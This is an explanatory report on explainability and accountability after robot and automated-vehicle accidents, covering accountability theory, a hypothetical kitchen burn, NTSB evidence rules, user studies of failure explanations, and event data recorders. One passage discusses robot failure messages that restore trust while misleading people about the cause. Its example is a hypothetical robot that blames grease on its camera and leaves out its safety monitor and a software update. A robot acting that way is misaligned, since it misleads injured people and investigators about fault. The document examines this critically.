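# Explainability Requirements for Robots and Automated Vehicles After an Accident

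## What accountability means when a robot injures someone

Explainability requirements are duties to be able to show why a machine behaved as it did. They come from statutes, courts and engineering specifications. They matter most after an accident, when investigators, regulators, courts, insurers and the injured person all want reasons. Robots and automated vehicles are examples of what engineers now call embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, concede that the term is partly marketing, since the field grew out of decades of ordinary robotics.

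In 1979, Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant, became what is thought to be the first person to die in an industrial robot accident, as Winfield, Winkle and colleagues recount in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). A US government institute counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Factory robots mostly worked behind safety fences among trained staff, but newer robots work in restaurants, homes and streets among people with no training. On 14 November 2026, a boy in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea, looked behind him as he walked and collided with a serving robot. Hot soup spilled onto his arm and caused second-degree burns, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026). His guardian is discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurer and reportedly pursuing a criminal complaint, while people online argue about whether the guardian or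 the restaurant was at fault.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Politicians and companies often use the word loosely, but this definition is narrow enough to check whether a given arrangement meets it. Bovens was writing about European officials, who answer to parliaments, courts and auditors. The definition also fits fairly well when a robot maker must answer to a court, a safety regulator or the family of a burned child.

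Bovens's definition also excludes much of what people call accountability. A company that publishes its source code is transparent, but Bovens treats transparency only as a precondition for accountability, and no particular person or body has the job of examining the code. A press statement doesn't qualify either if nobody can demand more information. Unlike some other scholars, Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, though they need not be formal. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but still obtains redress.

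Scholars disagree about what someone held accountable should face consequences for. In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) compare Bovens's definition with that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who ties the sanction to a failure to explain and treats punishment for the conduct itself as a separate matter. For a robot maker, this is the difference between being fined for withholding the robot's logs and having to pay for the burn it caused. Kacianka and Pretschner argue that engineers should choose a definition before they design anything, because the choice affects what the system has to log. That seems right, and engineers often skip this step.

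Accountability is distinct from liability and responsibility. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the intergovernmental body's principles for AI, uses "liability" for the adverse legal implications of an action or a failure to act. "Responsibility" is broader, and can mean a moral expectation or a causal link between an actor and an outcome. In practice, an insurer can pay for a burn without anyone ever learning why the robot failed to stop. A manufacturer can also fully explain what happened without owing any compensation.

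The robot is never the actor in this relation, because it cannot owe an explanation or suffer a penalty. Whatever it logs or prints is evidence that some person or company uses in giving an account. That person or company is often hard to identify, because so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A home robot has a manufacturer, perhaps a separate supplier of the neural network, a retailer and an owner. Blame tends to fall on whichever human was closest to the controls, even when that person had little control over the machine. Researchers who study automation call this position a "moral crumple zone".

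### From sensing to movement

Anyone trying to establish who did what in an accident first needs to know how the machine produces a movement. Every robot has sensors, a process that chooses an action, and actuators, which are the motors that carry it out. Pepper, a social robot that Winfield and colleagues use as an example, has 25 sensors and 20 motors. An automated car works the same way, except that its actuators control steering and brakes instead of arms.

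In a modular system, engineers build the middle of the chain as separate programs. A perception program turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions, including, for example, a person 90 centimetres away. A planner uses the list to compute a path for the hand that avoids the person. A controller then converts the path into motor commands, many times a second, and corrects for error as the arm moves. Engineers can save the data passed between programs and read it later. If the person is missing from the list, perception failed. If the list is right but the path runs through the person, the planner failed. If the path was safe but the arm left it, the fault is in the controller or the motors.

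A system learned end to end has no such checkpoints. The current example is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and language instructions into robot movements. In the form that Perlo and colleagues describe, the network predicts the next movement in a sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. It does not have to produce a list of objects along the way. An investigator has the images that went in, the commands that came out, and a very large number of learned numerical weights in between. A maker can also combine the two designs, for example by running a conventional safety monitor alongside a learned controller.

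Software is only one possible cause of an injury. Perlo and colleagues also list badly specified goals, hardware malfunctions and a lack of common sense, such as when a robot puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Another cause they list is the "reality gap", which means that models trained in simulation tend to behave differently in real rooms. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while far fewer covered cybersecurity or safety standards.

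A robot's surroundings and users matter as much as its decision software. Winfield and colleagues describe an invented case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls while reaching for a high cupboard and her assistance robot never raises the alarm. The cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors. The wireless link to the home's central hub had been dropping out for a day. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked because its signal went through the same hub. The robot had announced the lost connection to Rose, but she probably did not understand the problem. An investigator who examined only the decision software would have missed most of these problems.

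An invented case can't show frequency, and real figures are scarce. The best figures Winfield and colleagues found come from a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and manipulators between 1989 and 2006. Only about a fifth happened while the machine was running undisturbed, and many of the others happened during troubleshooting. These figures are old and come from factories, so they may not hold for homes, but they are a reason to look at what people were doing around the machine.

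### A burn in a kitchen

Home robots that handle food are already leaving the laboratory. 1X has taken preorders for its humanoid Neo at $20,000 (Merritt, 2026), and The Robot Report describes it as shipping with basic skills and learning others through use. In China, a first batch of 100 household robots from GigaAI has entered home testing. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* describes one of them heating and serving fried chicken (Shen and Du, 2026). The following accident is hypothetical but involves nothing unusual.

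On a Saturday evening, the owner of a home robot told it to move a pan of hot oil from the hob to the worktop by the sink, a metre and a half away. The robot had a wheeled base, two arms, a camera in its head and another on each wrist. A vision-language-action (VLA) model produced the arm movements. A separate safety monitor, written in conventional code, was supposed to slow or stop the arm whenever it detected a person too close. Nobody was operating the robot remotely. Software version 4.2 had replaced version 4.1 overnight three days earlier, and in the release notes the maker promised only smoother handling of cookware. The robot had moved pans in this kitchen about thirty times under version 4.1 without a spill, but this was its first pan under version 4.2.

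A guest stood at the worktop, a little under a metre from the pan's path. When the pan was halfway across, the guest turned and took half a step towards the hob to pick up a glass. The arm did not stop. It swung left, towards the guest, and the pan tipped. About 0.8 seconds after the step, oil spilled over the guest's forearm and caused a second-degree burn.

Other circumstances may have mattered. Steam from a second pot was drifting across the head camera's view, and grease had dulled the lens of one wrist camera. The manual told users to keep other people a metre away while the robot carried anything hot, and the owner had not passed this on. Afterwards the owner pressed the stop button, cooled the guest's arm under the tap, mopped the floor and washed the pan. An hour later the owner restarted the robot so that it could drive to its charger, and it stayed online.

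Investigators in aviation, rail and health care ask what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent a repeat. Winfield and colleagues want investigators of robot accidents to ask the same questions, and to keep them separate from the question of who must answer for the accident. Airlines and hospitals typically separate their safety teams from line management and discipline, because staff speak more freely when nobody will use their words against them.

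An account of what happened in the kitchen covers where the guest stood, when the arm swung, and when the pan tipped. The cause could involve the update, the steam, the greasy lens, the monitor's stopping distance, or several of these together. Prevention can begin before either question is answered. A lid on the pan would probably have protected the guest regardless of why the arm swung. The guardian in Pocheon proposed similar fixes, covers for the soup and lower shelves for hot dishes, which would help whether or not the robot had detected the boy.

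The question of who must answer for an injury depends on the others, but answering them does not settle it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's formulation, in which establishing facts and assigning causality are themselves part of holding someone to account. But if investigators found that version 4.2 had shortened the distance at which the monitor stops the arm, they would know a good deal about why the guest was burned. They would still have to decide whether to hold the maker, the supplier of the network or an owner who ignored the manual accountable.

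### Why "why did it move?" has no single answer

Even the question of what caused an injury is less simple than it looks, because every event has a long causal history, most of which explains nothing to the person asking. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, imagines students who explain a late essay by starting with the Big Bang. Similarly, the electricity supply was a cause of the burn, but citing it would not explain the burn to someone who asks why it happened.

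Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, thought that which causes we cite to explain an event depends largely on the contrast in the question. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A contrastive explanation tells them why it happened and a named alternative did not. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India and not other countries. Both are real causes of the famine, but each answers only one of the questions. Lipton's rule is to look for a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

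Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) drew on more than 250 publications and brought this idea to computer science. One of its examples is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door shut, but fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Miller also cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish contrasts within one object, between objects, and over time, all of which occur in the kitchen example.

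| Why did the arm swing left… | Kind of contrast | Where an answer might lie |
|---|---|---|
| …and not stop? | Within one object | What the safety monitor detected, and its stopping distance |
| …and not right? | Within one object | What the cameras showed on each side, and how the network responded |
| …on Saturday, and not on thirty earlier occasions? | Over time | Version 4.2, the guest's step, the steam |
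| …when another robot of the same model would have stopped? | Between objects | The greasy lens, or a fault in this unit |

These questions require different evidence. In a later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller separates hypothetical foils from foils that actually occurred on another occasion. Logs may exist for the thirty earlier pans because they actually occurred, but somebody has to work out what would have produced the stop, which never happened.

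The choice of foil can also favour one side. The maker will prefer to ask why the accident happened that evening and not on earlier ones, because one true answer is that the guest took a half-step. The guest will prefer to ask why the arm did not stop, because the answer involves the monitor. Both explanations can be true, so a court or regulator should be suspicious of one that doesn't state its foil.

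Contrasts have limits. At least three things changed between the earlier pans and Saturday's. Lipton admits that real cases seldom offer a single difference, and leaves open how to handle several. Ideally, Lipton writes, we would compare an instance with itself, altered so that the effect does not occur. Nobody can do that with a kitchen, but investigators can get closer with software if they can run the recorded inputs through the same version again. Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has an implicit foil. Some people want the whole causal chain, and a safety investigator may well be one of them. Miller's reply concerns ordinary listeners, who would find a complete chain too much to take in.

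### What physical harm adds

Nobody can rerun the kitchen accident with one detail changed, the way a bank can later rerun a loan application it refused. If the robot's hand was moving at half a metre per second, it covered 40 centimetres between the guest's step and the spill. The owner had hardly any time to see what was going wrong and reach the stop button, and neither the owner nor the guest is likely to remember the order of events reliably. In the invented case of Rose, she remembers nothing after she slipped, and the neighbour who found her was too shocked to notice where the robot was.

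The scene cannot be restored either. The oil has gone down the drain, and no one can measure how full the pan was or exactly where the guest's feet were. The owner meant well but destroyed some of this evidence. The restart may have wiped the robot's working memory, and a data recorder with limited storage overwrites its oldest entries as the robot keeps running. If the maker sends out version 4.3 on Monday, the robot will no longer contain the software that moved the pan, and an investigator will need the maker's archived copy. Winfield and colleagues wrote that Rose's family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong, and that the manufacturer might not have the tools to find out either.

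## Who asks for an explanation, and what each one needs

At least eight parties may want to know why the robot's arm swung towards the guest in the kitchen, and each has a different decision to make. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues argued in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that designers, users and regulators each need transparency "in a manner sufficient for their needs", and the engineering standard IEEE 7001 later graded transparency by audience. After a machine injures someone, people outside those three groups also need an explanation. The times in this table are based on each party's decision and are not legal deadlines.

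| Who asks | What they must decide | Detail they need | How soon | Most damaging error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured person or family | Whether to claim, and against whom | A plain account of events, and who controlled each part of the machine | Basic facts in days, the rest before any settlement | Believing that they caused their own injury |
| User or operator | Whether to switch the machine on again | The condition that triggered the failure, and a remedy | Minutes | Believing that a fault has gone when it has not |
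| Safety investigator | What changes to recommend | The full sequence, with every contributing condition | Evidence in hours, findings in months | Stopping at the first plausible cause |
| Regulator | Whether to suspend or recall a model | Whether other units share the fault | Days | Taking a fleet-wide fault for a one-off |
| Court | Who is liable or guilty | Evidence that the other side can test | Months or years | Accepting a plausible story about the wrong cause |
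| Insurer | Whom to pay, and from whom to recover the money | Who or what was in control, the software version, whether the owner followed the manual | Weeks | Charging the loss to the wrong party |
| Manufacturer | What to repair, and whether to stop the fleet | Recorded inputs, exact software version, internal states | Hours | Repairing the wrong component |
| Component supplier | Whether its part failed, and which other customers to warn | What the part received and what it put out | Days | Clearing a faulty part that other makers also use |

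The guest needs very little engineering detail. But a guest who hears only that "a person moved into the arm's path" may conclude that the burn was their own fault and never file a claim. Injured people will also have questions that an explanation of the cause wouldn't answer. The closest evidence comes from would-be passengers. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people six half-minute videos filmed through a windscreen and told them that the car was driving itself. Two of the videos showed crashes and two showed near-crashes. Participants typed questions to the car, and a researcher posing as the car answered.

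They asked more than 300 questions. In about 37 per cent, they tried to diagnose what had happened or disputed the car's decisions. Another 24 per cent were about recovering from the incident, such as whether anyone was hurt and whether the car had recorded the other vehicle's number plate. Each main question led to three or four follow-ups on average, so a single printed statement would probably not have been enough for these people. They had only watched a video, but someone claiming for a burned arm would also want the number plate.

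The owner's needs arise first, and meeting them can spoil the evidence for everyone else. For instance, the owner may have restarted the robot and destroyed working memory that the investigator, the maker and a court would all want. The most useful first message to an owner therefore probably says to keep clear of the robot, not to restart it, and whom to call, without giving a cause.

An investigator wants the account to include the steam, the greasy lens and the unshared safety warning even if version 4.2 turns out to be the main cause, because somebody could change each of them. A regulator needs far less, only enough evidence to justify a suspension, because if version 4.2 makes arms swing towards people, other kitchens are at risk the same evening. Missing a fault leads to more burns, while a needless suspension leaves owners without a robot for a few days. How quickly the regulator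 hears about the accident depends on the maker's reporting duties.

A court needs a faithful explanation, one that identifies what actually caused the behaviour and is not merely plausible. Courts seldom reopen a finished case when better evidence turns up, so a wrong explanation does lasting damage. Whether the guest can get a faithful explanation depends partly on how much data the maker has to disclose in litigation. An insurer can pay the guest without any explanation, but it needs to know the cause later, when it tries to recover the money from the maker and the maker replies that the owner never passed on the one-metre warning.

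The maker must explain the accident to others and also wants an explanation for itself. Its engineers need enough detail to reproduce the swing, though most of that detail would be useless to the guest. The supplier of the neural network needs to know only whether the network received a clear picture and produced a bad movement, or received a picture so full of steam that no network could have used it. Both companies have a reason to stop looking once the evidence suggests that the fault lies outside their own component.

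### Investigation without blame

Safety investigators and courts often want the same logs and witnesses, and aviation has long kept their work separate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. An investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, and states must keep it separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings that apportion blame or liability. They must also withhold witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and similar records, unless a competent authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to investigations. The investigating state sends out a preliminary report within 30 days and aims to publish the final report within twelve months.

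The United States also has a rule of evidence for reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB report on an accident or its investigation "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over anything the report covers. The rule dates from a 1958 statute. Because it forbids use as well as admission, a lawyer cannot avoid it by giving the report to an expert witness who then testifies.

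The statute bars from litigation the Board accident report, which contains the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. The Board's regulations, in the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, distinguish this from the factual accident report, which contains the results of the investigator's work. Under the regulations, no statute bars the factual report from litigation, and the Board does not object to its admission. A jury can therefore learn from the factual report how fast an automated car was travelling and when it braked, but not what the Board thought caused the crash.

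Lawyers can lose the use of facts they take from a document the court won't admit. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, one side relied on the NTSB report and argued that it had used only factual findings. The court still struck the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It*.

Section 1154(a) sets separate rules for recordings. If the Board has not published a recording from a cockpit or surface vehicle recorder, a party to a lawsuit can obtain it only by showing that a fair trial requires it, and the court must then restrict who sees it. The section defines a recorder as a voice or video recorder, so it does not cover a log of speeds and steering commands.

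The usual argument for separating safety investigations from litigation is that it encourages candour, as it does for safety teams in airlines and hospitals. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists further aims of the NTSB's litigation rules, including preserving the Board's impartiality and not spending public money on other people's disputes. Separation is also fairer to defendants, because jurors would probably defer to a federal agency's finding of probable cause. The Board reaches that finding without applying a court's standard of proof or letting the parties cross-examine its witnesses as they would at trial. A parallel railway statute, *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, also covers the accident reports that railway companies file themselves, so a company can report its own accident fully without giving claimants evidence to use against it.

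Injured people bear much of the burden of these rules. In the Northern District of Illinois' *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), the plaintiffs planned to use the NTSB's report to support claims for injuries, deaths and punitive damages. General Electric, which made the engine, and United, the airline, moved to exclude the whole report. The NTSB commonly lets manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations as parties because it needs their technical knowledge, but its rules exclude people who represent claimants or insurers. A manufacturer can therefore follow the technical work as it happens, while a claimant has to pay experts to repeat much of it. After a robot accident, those experts may be unable to repeat it at all without the manufacturer's archived software.

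The candour argument is about people, but much of the evidence about a robot comes from its logs. A wrist camera records the same image whether or not a claimant will see it, so giving the guest a copy does little harm to the investigation. However, the maker decides what the robot logs, and it has a reason to record less if it expects claimants to use the logs. A legal minimum for recording would deal with that better than secrecy would. It seems sensible to share the machine's records and the investigators' factual findings but protect witness statements and opinions about cause, as the American rules roughly do. Those rules wouldn't currently help in the kitchen, because the NTSB investigates transport.

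In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues describe an attempt to apply the aviation model to robots. Their project, RoboTIPS, is developing an ethical black box, the robot equivalent of a flight recorder, and planned to test it in mock investigations with witnesses. They also want users to be able to ask the robot "why did you just do that?" and get a simple answer drawn from the same data. They don't want anyone to treat that answer as neutral, so investigators would weigh it against accounts from human witnesses and experts. But the owner would hear the robot's answer long before an investigator arrived, and might well repeat it as their own memory of what happened.

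### What experiments have found about failure explanations

Most experiments on explaining robot failures have tested ordinary users, with failures that hurt nobody. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked what a householder needs to know to help a robot that has stopped halfway through a job. They simulated a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm, carrying things like a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and made it fail for six reasons. Some were visible in the scene, and others were faults in the robot's hardware or software.

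The researchers recruited 80 people online, dropped 10 who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help, and compared the other 70 across five conditions. One group got no explanation. A second read only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find the object. A third also read the reason, such as that the object was hidden from view. The fourth and fifth groups read the same explanations as the second and third, respectively, plus the last step the robot had completed. Every participant first diagnosed six failures without help and then twelve more in their assigned condition, so the researchers could measure improvement.

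People who read the reason for a failure improved more at naming its cause than people who read only the failed action (p = 0.014) or nothing (p = 0.0012). Knowing the last completed step also helped, compared with no explanation. Combining the failed action, the reason and the last completed step worked best, especially for internal faults, which were not visible in the pictures. The evidence was weaker for choosing the right remedy. Neither reasons nor history had a significant overall effect on that choice, though each was better than no explanation in a direct comparison. With only 13 to 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

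Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write such explanations from the robot's recorded state. In a second study, set in an office that was not in the training data, its explanations worked as well as the hand-written ones. But the researchers knew the single cause and remedy of each failure they studied, whereas the burn in the kitchen may have several causes that nobody knows at first.

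LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, studied when a robot should explain a failure. In their videos, a Fetch robot failed while collecting screws for gearbox kits because the screw bin was empty, someone had moved the bin, or the kit's tray was out of reach. Each of 186 participants watched all three failures, each with a different type of explanation. The basic explanation stated only that the robot could not complete its task. The reactive explanation came after the failure and named the missed goal and the failed action. For the proactive explanation, the robot also checked whether its assumptions about the scene still held, so it could give a reason before attempting the action.

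Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the proactive explanation. Trust in the robot was also highest with the proactive explanation, at 4.47 on a seven-point scale, against 4.08 with the reactive one and 3.66 with the basic message. When the tray was out of reach, 81 per cent identified the cause after a proactive explanation, 39 per cent after a reactive one and 33 per cent after the basic message. The proactive explanations came earlier but also contained more information, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of timing and content.

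In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had people fill a shelf with a robot, and found that success in resolving a failure depended on the type of failure as well as the level of explanation. The 24 participants in Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld's *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (2024) preferred speech to visual and other non-verbal cues because it was more human-like.

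Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, showed 74 people a Pepper robot failing at household tasks. In one version, the robot said it could not find the television, while its camera view showed a box around the television. Agreement between the media modestly affected whether people judged the explanation correct and sufficient. If an explanation were wrong but consistent in every medium, people would have no such disagreement to alert them to the error.

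In a second study, with 83 people, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answering passengers' questions improves their understanding. A written account of the incident followed by a chance to ask questions worked better than the video alone or questions alone. In the first study, people had often struggled to know what to ask. However, the videos came from a study of human drivers, so the answers could not describe a self-driving system's decisions. Experts had annotated what the human driver did, the researchers rewrote the experts' accounts as though the car were speaking, and a language model answered questions from the same notes. The study shows that people can learn from an accurate account, but it did not test whether a vehicle could produce one.

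### Explanations that satisfy and mislead

An explanation can raise trust and still leave people with the wrong idea of what caused a failure. The clearest case is LeMasurier and colleagues' empty bin. After the basic message, 24 per cent of viewers correctly answered that the bin had no screws, and 5 per cent thought the robot had failed to detect screws that were there. After the reactive explanation, those shares rose to 38 and 52 per cent respectively. The software generated that explanation from a template, with wording along the lines of "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". This was literally true, since there were no screws to detect, but it led about half the viewers to suspect the robot's vision when the problem was that nobody had filled the bin.

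With the three scenarios pooled, the reactive explanation raised people's trust in the robot and their confidence in their own diagnosis, the latter from 5.2 to 5.7 out of seven. The pooled ratings don't show whether the misled viewers were among the more trusting ones, but a maker that measured only trust and confidence would have called this explanation a success. The proactive explanation did better in the same scenario, with 63 per cent correct, though 27 per cent still blamed the robot's vision.

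Much of the research on repairing trust measures trust, not whether people learned the cause. In *REX* (2024), for example, a robot that worked around household failures and explained what it had done increased people's trust and satisfaction. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to come and help. Half the players saw the message "I'm busy." The other half were told that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. Trust fell steeply in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. By the end of the game it had recovered to 7.9 among players who got the reason and to 6.2 among those who did not. The reason was true, but players knew about the evacuation only from the message, so a false message in the same words would presumably have raised trust just as much.

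Which explanation best restores trust also depends on factors other than the cause of the failure. Webb, Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors for a robot's failure repaired trust best. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises contrary research, in which apologies that blamed the robot worked better than denials. A study by Kim and Song, described in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), may reconcile these results, because it found that human-like agents regained more trust by accepting the fault and machine-like agents by blaming the environment. For delivery robots, *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that long explanations were best at repairing trust after a failure, while denials were best at preventing its loss.

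A designer who followed these results would assign blame partly by how human the robot looks, even though its appearance does not affect whether grease or version 4.2 caused the burn.

Trust can also return without an explanation. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had people watch a robot pick up and place objects and then bet money either on the robot or on a coin toss. Successful runs after a failure were enough to restore the robot's perceived reliability. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that when the automation failed in a driving simulator, drivers' trust dropped immediately and then recovered fully.

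In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's expressive apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. The share willing to give the robot another try fell from 90 per cent after one failure to 63 per cent after two. An injured guest may accept an apology without learning anything about the accident.

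*What did my car say?* (2025) tested 232 people in simulated drives and found that errors in the car's explanations lowered every rating, even that of its driving ability, although the driving was identical. But passengers in a simulator can compare what they hear with the road in front of them, whereas the guest, who was reaching for a glass, has no way to check a statement about the safety monitor's stopping distance.

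People also bring their own views about blame. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues report three experiments in which participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvre, and trusted them less. For legal manoeuvres, the difference depended on how acute the situation was. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, a later registered experiment by researchers in South Korea, tested 6,200 people to see whether lay people show a similar bias when they assign fault and award damages. If they do, a manufacturer has more to gain from an explanation that blames something other than the vehicle, and a claimant may sometimes do better with no explanation.

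One of the scripted messages in the delivery experiment would fit the kitchen case almost exactly. It attributed the mistake to "a smudge on my cameras, which confused my system", and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens, so the mistake would not happen again. If the kitchen robot gave a similar message about grease on its wrist camera and asked the owner to wipe it off, the owner could do so at once and would probably feel reassured. The message might be partly true, but it would put the fault on whoever should have cleaned the lens and leave out the safety monitor and version 4.2. Wiping the lens would also remove grease that an investigator would want to examine.

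Before selling a robot, its maker could test directly whether an explanation misleads people about fault. The maker could stage failures with known causes, as Das and LeMasurier did, give people the explanation, and ask them what went wrong and who could have prevented it. LeMasurier and colleagues asked only about the cause. Zhang and colleagues asked about blame, but they compared drivers rather than explanations.

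## What the machine must record

A faithful explanation of the kitchen burn depends first on what the robot stored during the 0.8 seconds before the oil spilled. Among machines on the ground, cars have the most developed recording rules. A vehicle's event data recorder (EDR) stores seconds of crash data, such as speed and braking. It continuously overwrites its memory as the car drives and keeps the contents only when a trigger, such as an airbag firing, indicates a crash.

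### What speed and braking leave out

Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian, and its event data recorder (EDR) shows a steady 50 km/h until half a second before impact, then hard braking. The perception program may have missed the pedestrian until then. Or it may have detected the pedestrian early, but the planner wrongly predicted that they would wait at the kerb. Or the planner may have commanded braking in time, but the brakes responded late. A person may also have been driving. The speed curve would look much the same in each case, because the EDR records what the car did and very little about the steps that led to it.

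Faster sampling does not solve this, because it gives an investigator a much better record of the car's motion but no more information about its software. In March 2026 a working group of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, chose ten samples a second instead of two for the next version of its EDR rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the negotiating papers, industry objected to the burden, while regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing accidents. At 50 km/h a car travels almost seven metres between samples at the slower rate and 1.4 metres at the faster one.

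The UN rule on EDRs, as the European Union publishes it, keeps the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event out of the recorded data. UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) adapts the rule to automated vehicles and keeps these exclusions, extending the one about drivers to any user. The exclusions protect privacy, but without a clock time, investigators have to align EDR data with other records by matching events, such as the same sudden deceleration. The UN rule also does not require a data item if the car has no working sensor for it.

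Investigators can ask a human driver what they saw. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering standards body, notes that when there is no driver, the driving system could hold the only first-hand record of a collision. SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* accordingly recommends recording 39 data elements, which cover both what the system detected and what it did.

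### The ethical black box

The most detailed public proposal for robots is the ethical black box, which Winfield and Jirotka first argued for in 2017. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard that anyone may implement for free. The ethical black box is modeled on the flight recorder, which larger aircraft have carried since 1958. Modern flight recorders store more than 1,000 parameters.

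The draft has three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. A single "data data" record works as a table of contents, giving the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. The remaining "robot data" records describe what the robot sensed and did. When the memory is full, the next robot data record overwrites the oldest.

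Robot data records have fields for the position each motor was told to reach and the position it actually reached, which is enough to separate a bad command from a motor that failed to obey. Other fields take readings from touch, infrared, temperature and motion sensors, camera stills, sound clips, typed or spoken commands, the robot's replies, and its wireless signal. The draft's example comes from a simple two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors:

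| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD, ebbT | 2022:04:20, 16:40:20:000 | Date and time of the record |
| batL | 255 | Battery level |
| actV 001, 002 | −175.54, 102.09 | Angles of the left and right wheels |
| irSe 006, 007 | 0.23, 0.15 | Infrared sensors 6 and 7 (the other six all read 0.05) |
| decC | 0020: obstacle detected | Decision code and reason, here a left turn to avoid an obstacle on the right |
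| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum for the record |

From this record, a reader can directly answer the contrastive question of why the robot turned left and not right. Two sensors gave higher readings than the rest, and the decision field identifies the obstacle. The example is also visibly a first draft, since it lacks the robot's own clock time, which the list of fields marks as required.

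More seriously, nearly every field in a robot data record is optional, including the decision and its reason, so a maker could comply with the draft without recording any decisions. The meta data record has an optional field for the robot's version number but no separate field for the control software, so the record might not show whether version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software moved the pan.

The suggested recording rates are too slow for a moving arm. Winfield and colleagues propose recording motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images about every ten seconds by default, and logging commands as they occur. If the kitchen accident fell at a random point in these cycles, the log had a 40 per cent chance of including a motor reading from the 0.8 seconds before the spill, and an 8 per cent chance of including an image from a given camera. These rates may suit a small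 robot that rolls around and talks, which is the kind the draft was meant for.

The decision field assumes that a robot picks from a list of coded actions, such as "turn left" or "stop", which is a problem for learned controllers. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such list. It outputs motor targets many times a second, usually without a stated reason that could be recorded. A manufacturer could have a language model write a reason based on the images, but that would be a post hoc explanation, produced after the decision by a separate method, and an investigator might easily mistake it for a record of the cause.

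The draft also requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. In a footnote, Winfield and colleagues admit that this conflicts with their plan for robots to answer users' questions from the same data, because the control system would have to read the recorder. Giving a separate program read-only access to a copy of the data would probably avoid the conflict.

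### The UN rules for automated vehicles

Nobody has to fit an ethical black box, but binding rules for road vehicles are close. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two texts on automated driving systems (ADS). An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, at least under defined conditions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and certain light vehicles, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a parallel text under a different treaty, to which the United States belongs.

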